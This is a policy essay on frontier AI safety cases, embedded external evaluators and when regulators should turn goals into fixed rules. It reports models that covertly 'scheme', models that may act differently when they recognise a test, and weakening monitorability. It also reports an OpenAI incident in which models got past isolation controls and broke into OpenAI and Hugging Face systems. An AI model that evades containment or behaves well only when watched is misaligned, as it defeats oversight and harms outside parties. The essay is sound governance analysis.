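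AISI's figure does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. A model can mention that it may be in a test without acting on that. It might also mention this just as often in ordinary use, in which case its test behaviour could still be typical. To find out, a developer would have to compare how often the model mentions a possible test in each setting, and check whether it behaves differently when it does.

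Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has worked with OpenAI on experiments that give some evidence that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In other joint work, a training method cut the rate of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues unintended aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues present this as an example of risk reduction, and it may well be one. But if the training also made the model better at recognising tests, some of the fall would not carry over to real use.

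Developers can make their tests more realistic, and they can monitor models in real work, but monitoring depends on being able to see what a model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. The safeguards argument is therefore getting harder to support at the same time as the propensity argument, which is a problem for developers whose models are also becoming too capable for the inability argument.

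### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its own safeguards failed. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, its models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities, but that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

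In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The company also began rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20%. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

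During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

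By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a series of reviews, which it describes in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The emphasis changes at each stage:

- **Research.** OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment.
- **Use by staff.** It tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
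- **Release.** It also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of customers.

Starting this early makes sense. The Hugging Face incident happened long before customers could use the models, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late.

Both publications describe a process, not a finished safety case for a particular model that METR could examine claim by claim. Outsiders can judge whether OpenAI is asking sensible questions, but not yet how well it answers them.

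### Do these arguments deserve the name?

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, doubt that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case method properly. Frontier researchers justify safety cases by the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Feakins and colleagues argued that this record is relevant only if the researchers also adopt the practices behind it.

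Their main complaint is that much of the research treats a safety case as a justification for release. The developer tests a finished model, fails to find a dangerous behaviour and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are one part of the argument. By the same reasoning, a frontier safety case should explain what the developer did about dangerous knowledge when it chose the training data, and what it will do if a problem appears after release.

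Other complaints concern the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on a piece of evidence, with no reasoning to show why that evidence is enough. Another influential paper suggests reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, but Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

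*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a related proposal from York by Habli and others, calls for arguments that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical reasoning so that readers can trace it. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, such as starting from the context of use and matching effort to risk. Grounding an argument is easier for a hospital's use of a chatbot than for the general-purpose model underneath. The developer and the hospital could each write a safety case, but the English health service seldom gets both.

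The criticism about timing seems right, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. The criticism applies less well to Anthropic's August report, which includes claims about the training process and about use inside the company. It is also unclear how far traditional practice would solve the hardest problems. Feakins and colleagues give an example argument in Goal Structuring Notation that covers weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The diagram is easy to follow, but its evidence boxes contain placeholders, such as a technique that reduces dangerous outputs "by X%", and nobody in either field can yet say what X has to be.

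According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people think about the evidence, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting it. His objection is similar to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

The best reply is that even an imperfect argument exposes its own gaps. Feakins and colleagues say the aim of building one is to help developers examine the steps they have taken and notice what is missing. METR's reviews partly support this reply. Because Anthropic had separated its claims about capability, alignment and safeguards, METR could accept the rating and still identify which claims did little to support it. METR could not have done this with a bare statement that the risk was low. But the gaps came to light because someone outside the company had the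 time, skill and permission to look for them.

### What assessors can see, publish and stop

Until recently, outside testers usually received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a finished model may detect that it is being tested.

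In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to its own employees' (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its right to veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's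 internal tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, because the assessors do not have the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definite answer to its main questions. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is a valuable protection because readers could otherwise assume that a review that found no problems had examined everything.

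Assessors in older industries often have less freedom to publish than reviewers of frontier developers' safety arguments, but more power. Under UL 4600, the safety case can stay private. Offshore and medical device regulators can refuse approval, and a railway applicant that disagrees with its assessment body still needs a public authority's permission.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential, but their authority comes from law and the bank cannot send them away. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, calls the comparison misleading in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic to meet accountants' standard of independence.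 METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

These ties are a fair concern, although METR's verdicts in 2026 do not read like those of an assessor beholden to developers. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for its study of automated research, apart from free use of the company's models. Formal separation does not guarantee a proper check either, as QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod showed.

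How much the public can check still varies by project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted almost nothing important to its conclusions. Later in the year, however, Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence on automated research. When METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October, Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing a verdict that the risk was high. Under the newer terms, METR could publish that verdict without permission, but Anthropic could go on using the models.

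## When should a goal be turned into a fixed rule?

Fixed rules are easy to check but may require the wrong technique, while goals allow better methods but need a capable and independent judge. An official can tell whether a company missed a reporting deadline by checking the date. In contrast, METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess how much the company's models had sped up its research.

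### The case for starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this trade-off to frontier AI. Their "principles" are broad goals, such as making frontier systems safe and secure. Because a single law can sensibly contain both principles and rules, they choose between them separately for each requirement. They ask how specific the requirement should be allowed to get, and then whether lawmakers, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details.

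"From Principles to Rules" considers how specific requirements should be for nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. It argues that rules could already be quite specific about what developers report to governments, how AI-generated content is labeled and how outsiders report ordinary software bugs. Security requirements could be moderately specific. It recommends keeping requirements abstract, even in voluntary standards, for testing dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse, screening training data and setting capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice, published a year later, similarly sets fixed reporting deadlines but leaves testing duties open-ended.

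They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, urgently building up the regulators' expertise, and adding rules as good practice emerges. They suggest that developers might submit a safety case before deployment and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, much as METR's staff now do at Anthropic.

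The chapter lists seven assumptions behind this advice and says a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is wrong. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators will find it much easier to assess a company's safety practices than to specify them. That is plausible when an argument has visible gaps, but less so when the developer ran all the tests and chose which results to show.

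Later writers have mostly added reasons to be wary of fixed rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI, in which companies must plan how to control their own risks. The uses of AI are too varied for fixed barriers, according to a summary in Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). But management-based regulation protects other people only if there is continuing human oversight, a requirement Coglianese and Crum accept.

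Other work concerns the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major frontier AI rule relied on the belief that new capabilities came mainly from ever larger initial training runs. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, so a threshold based on training computation could miss a dangerous model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models, partly because any threshold for models soon goes out of date.

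### When a rule pays for itself

Much of the theory comes from legal scholarship that predates modern AI. Decker summarises an influential argument by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow that the choice depends on when officials should work out what is acceptable. They do this before anyone acts if they set a rule, and case by case afterwards if they set a goal. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, so it suits situations that recur often in much the same form.

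Suppose a rule costs a regulator £2 million to write and £1,000 for each check, while a goal costs £200,000 to write and £40,000 for each expert judgement. The rule costs £1.8 million more at the start but saves £39,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 47 cases. A regulator of warehouse robots might assess that many in a month. A regulator that assesses 15 frontier models a year would need just over three years to recover the extra cost, and would never recover it if it had to rewrite the rule every two years.

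The calculation leaves out harm, and Kaplow's framework also assumes that officials would choose the same requirement whether they decided early or late. This is a poor assumption for machine learning, because a committee that writes a rule today knows less than an assessor will know in two years. A fixed rule could therefore save money but apply the wrong requirement.

### Five conditions

Whether to turn a goal into a fixed rule depends partly on how well people understand the effect of the technique the rule would require. A committee can make a technique a minimum requirement if it knows that products without it are not safe enough. Declaring the technique sufficient takes more knowledge, because the committee must know that products using it are acceptably safe. For example, nobody knows how many test images are enough for a pedestrian detector, but ten are certainly too few. Committees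 can therefore write some useful rules while techniques are still immature, as long as nobody treats compliance as proof of safety.

A single rule for many different products will impose pointless work on some and miss dangers in others. Decker calls these false positives, where a rule forbids something harmless, and false negatives, where it allows something harmful. Both become more likely as products differ more.

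**A rule can limit an outcome itself if someone can measure that outcome before harm occurs.** Inspectors can measure a robot's stopping distance in an afternoon, but nobody can directly observe how well a nuclear plant would resist a meltdown, so regulators rely on models and simulations. Some of the scholars Decker cites think these can lead to "legitimate self-delusion".

A regulator that knows much less than the developer will write bad rules, which favours keeping the goal. But it will also be bad at judging the developer's argument that the goal has been met, which favours a fixed rule. The choice depends on which of these two jobs the regulator does less badly, and whether it can hire help for either.

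A rule has to stay useful long enough to justify the work of writing it, which is harder when the technology changes quickly. Rules about paperwork and statistics tend to last longer than rules about a particular kind of model.

The developer's incentives also matter, but it is unclear whether they favor a fixed rule or a goal. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company inclined to cut corners might exploit loopholes in a rule or interpret a principle to suit itself. Decker adds that people tend to be overconfident about their own compliance, so even an honest company may overrate its argument that it complies.

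| Condition | Incident deadline | Detector test set | Missing dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the technique | Uncertain, but a wrong number does little damage | Known well enough for a minimum | Poorly known |
| Variety of systems | Hardly matters | Large between applications, smaller within one | Large, since the best test methods differ between models |
| Measurement before harm | Easy | Possible for the conditions tested | Only partly possible |
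| Regulator's knowledge | Sufficient | Sufficient for the statistics | Well behind the developer's |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
| Best starting point | A rule | A fixed minimum plus an argument | An argument, with a few fixed duties |

### A deadline for reporting incidents

If a law required developers to report serious incidents "promptly", officials would have to decide in each case whether, say, nine days was prompt. A fixed deadline removes the need for that judgment. California chose 15 days and New York 72 hours, and probably neither is exactly right. A poorly chosen deadline does little harm, because a late report is still useful and lawmakers can change the deadline without learning anything new about machine learning.

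The deadline is also useful because a company that has just had an embarrassing incident has a strong incentive to interpret "promptly" loosely. Schuett and colleagues similarly favour specific duties to share information because companies' interests may differ from the public's.

A very short deadline for reporting an incident can produce reports with little in them, because engineers may need weeks to find the cause. The rule can therefore require a brief notice within three days and a full account later. Defining an incident is harder. A regulator could list clear cases, such as a death or the theft of a model, and add a general duty to report anything comparably serious. Officials would then need to use judgement only when applying the general duty.

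### A minimum test set for an object detector

Suppose a standards committee wants warehouse robots to detect people reliably, and requires a miss rate of no more than 1% on 6,000 test images. A detector could pass while missing 60 people, all of them wheelchair users. The committee therefore divides the images into 20 conditions, such as wheelchair users, people crouching and people in dim light, and requires no misses on the 300 images of each. By the formula used earlier, 300 detections without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

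Requiring a detector to miss nobody in a test of 6,000 people would be a bad rule, though it looks rigorous. A detector that misses one person in 1,000, ten times better than the target of one in 100, would miss six on average. Its chance of missing none is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, so the rule would reject almost every detector of that quality. Developers would also have a strong incentive to choose easy images.

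The committee could instead require 775 images for each condition and allow up to three misses. A detector that misses 1% of people in some condition would still have only about a 5% chance of passing that part of the test. The better detector would pass all 20 parts about 85% of the time. The test would need 15,500 images instead of 6,000.

A fixed minimum number of images doesn't make them representative. A developer could take 775 successive frames of one colleague in a wheelchair, which would amount to little more than one independent test. The committee can require different people and different sites, but it can't list every condition that matters in every warehouse. The developer should therefore have to argue that the 20 conditions cover the dangers at its own sites, and add others where they don't. Because the minimum is fixed, the assessor doesn't have to argue about sample size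 and has more time to judge whether the conditions are adequate.

### Proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Techniques for drawing out what a model can do, known as elicitation, are much less mature. Testers have to try different prompts, give the model tools, connect it to supporting software or train it further. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described such testing as more art than science. They noted that the best methods can differ sharply from one model to another, and that the developer's own staff usually know them best.

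Those staff work for a company that may benefit from a low score. Developers want their models to do well on most tests, so they try hard. But when they test whether a model can help make a weapon, a half-hearted attempt produces a lower score, which is more convenient for the developer. A rule that set only a maximum score would reward weak testing.

Success on a dangerous-capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a dangerous task under realistic conditions has the capability, but if a model fails, either it lacks the capability or the testers did not find the right method. A regulator can therefore require strict safeguards for any model that completes the dangerous task in a stated test, but it should not exempt a model from all safeguards because it failed.

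Other fixed duties can support the developer's argument without settling it. The regulator could require testers to use a version of the model without its refusal training, try each of the main elicitation methods, and record how much time and computation they spent. The developer would then have to argue that a determined attacker could not do much better, and address the possibility, described in the previous section, that the model recognised that it was being tested.

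### When the technique and the regulator are both weak

These conditions conflict for machine learning. Immature techniques are a reason to keep the goal, because any rule may be wrong, but a weak regulator is a reason to set a rule, because it cannot tell a good argument from one that is only well presented.

New Zealand's "leaky buildings" show how goal-based standards can fail. The country's old building codes were so complicated that inspectors chose which provisions to enforce. Decker reports that under the goal-based system that replaced them, builders widely adopted cheap new methods although little was known about how well they worked or how long they would last. Fixed rules can also fail. Investigators of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster criticised American offshore rules for covering many individual risks but missing dangers that arose from how people and equipment interacted.

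The possibility of catastrophe sharpens the conflict. Decker cites the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that after-the-fact penalties cannot deter a firm if the harm would far exceed what it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $100 million. They have little financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Some scholars conclude that such dangers call for prescriptive rules, but the regulatory scholar John Braithwaite, whom Decker also cites, thinks goals work best when the stakes are high and the setting is complex.

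The two positions are closer than they seem, because Shavell's point is mainly about acting before harm occurs. Regulators can also do that under a goal-based standard if nobody may operate until they have accepted the safety case. The Transportation Research Board notes that such a regime puts the burden on the firm to show that its plans are adequate. This helps a weak regulator, which can refuse approval when it does not understand the argument. But it must be willing to refuse often, and it needs political support to do so.

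### Ways to combine rules and goals

**A fixed minimum plus an argument** suits risks that people only partly understand. The Transportation Research Board found that pipeline and offshore regulators in four countries used specific rules for familiar dangers and required management plans for the rest. Suppose developers submit 20 dangerous designs, a required test catches 40% of them, and an assessor catches half of the remainder. The test stops eight and the assessor six, which leaves six. But if the assessor relaxes because a design has passed the test, and catches only a quarter of the remainder, nine get through. Without the test, an assessor who catches half would let ten through. The minimum therefore adds much less protection if people treat it as the whole requirement.

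**A default technique with justified departure** gives small firms a clear route and lets others innovate. In Britain, a firm that does not follow one of the Health and Safety Executive's approved codes of practice has to justify its alternative, as must railway applicants who depart from a code. Decker describes how a firm can game such choices by looking for loopholes in the default and claiming to have followed the goal only after somebody objects. Requiring firms to declare a departure in advance would prevent this. The design also needs a good default, which may not exist for a learned component. Many firms treat official guidance as compulsory, so a poor default could spread quickly.

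**A temporary ban** requires the least knowledge from the regulator, which does not need to know how to make the product safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair, clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases. If the product would have been useful, a ban deprives people of its benefits. It also prevents anyone from learning from ordinary use. The regulator should therefore state what evidence would end the ban. Otherwise, the ban could become permanent because nobody knows how to satisfy the regulator.

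**Starting with a small deployment and expanding it as evidence accumulates** limits the possible harm while developers learn. Suppose ten warehouse robots each run for 3,000 hours a year and injure nobody. Those 30,000 hours are evidence that the injury rate is below one per 10,000 hours. If the company then expands to 100 robots, there could be up to 30 injuries the following year at that rate. If it only doubles the fleet, there could be up to six. The regulator can set the size of each expansion by how many injuries it is prepared to risk, and stop the expansion if too many occur. This works badly for rare catastrophes, because a small trial will almost certainly include none. It also fails if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

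An expiry date forces officials to review a rule. ISO already sets expiry dates for provisional documents such as ISO/PAS 8800. The date should depend on how quickly the technology changes, and the regulator should start collecting evidence well before then. If the rule lapses, developers should still have to argue that their products are safe; otherwise a missed deadline at the regulator would remove the protection.

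| Design | What people must know first | What the regulator must be able to do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum plus argument | What is clearly too little | Check the minimum and judge the argument | The minimum becomes the target |
| Default with justified departure | At least one technique that works | Compare an alternative with the default | A poor default spreads |
| Temporary ban | What to ban, and that it may be very harmful | Detect violations | Nobody can show that it should end |
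| Widening deployment | How to detect early harm and limit it | Stop the expansion | The first serious harm is too large |
| Expiry date | How long the rule is likely to stay useful | Review it in time | The regulator renews it by habit |

### How incident data could change a rule

A practice could become a fixed rule in stages. First, one developer uses it in a safety case and explains why it should help. If others find it useful, the regulator can make it the default. The regulator would make it compulsory only with good evidence that it reduces harm across different products and that an inspector can tell whether a developer has done it properly.

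Suppose some warehouse robots have an independent sensor that checks for people, and others don't. Robots without the sensor cause 40 injuries in 4 million hours, or 10 per million, while robots with it cause 15 in 3 million, or 5 per million. The sensor appears to halve the injury rate, but with so few injuries, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about 10% to 72%. The companies that chose the sensor may also be more careful, which could explain some of the difference. This evidence is enough to make the sensor the default, but perhaps not to require it everywhere.

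Regulators need data on near misses as well as injuries, particularly where disasters are rare. The American offshore regulator enlisted the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to run a voluntary, confidential system for reporting near misses. The Transportation Research Board cautions that near misses may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as an enforceable target, but thinks they can help a regulator see whether its rules are working.

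For dangerous capabilities, the most useful near miss may be a test that failed to find an ability the model had. Regulators could record every such case that later testing reveals, and so learn which methods to require without waiting for an attack. Suppose later testers found missed abilities in 9 of 20 models whose first testers had only tried different prompts, but in 2 of 20 whose first testers had also trained the model further. If the later testing was equally thorough for both groups, regulators would have a good reason to require the extra training in every test for dangerous capabilities.

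It is hard to know when to withdraw a rule, because once a technique is compulsory, there are soon no products without it for comparison. If every robot has an extra sensor, falling injury rates could be due to the sensor or to better models. The regulator can preserve some evidence by exempting companies that make a convincing argument for another method, as the Health and Safety Executive did for SGN's gas trial, and then comparing the results. It should reconsider the rule if exempt products do as well as the others, if serious incidents keep happening at companies that comply, or if the technology the rule was written for has largely disappeared.

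America's nuclear regulator began moving from specific requirements towards broader principles in the 1990s. According to Schuett and colleagues, the requirements had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island, and many people considered them too burdensome. The regulator was better placed to make this change than most AI regulators would be, because the American military had developed nuclear technology first and government experts initially knew more than the industry.
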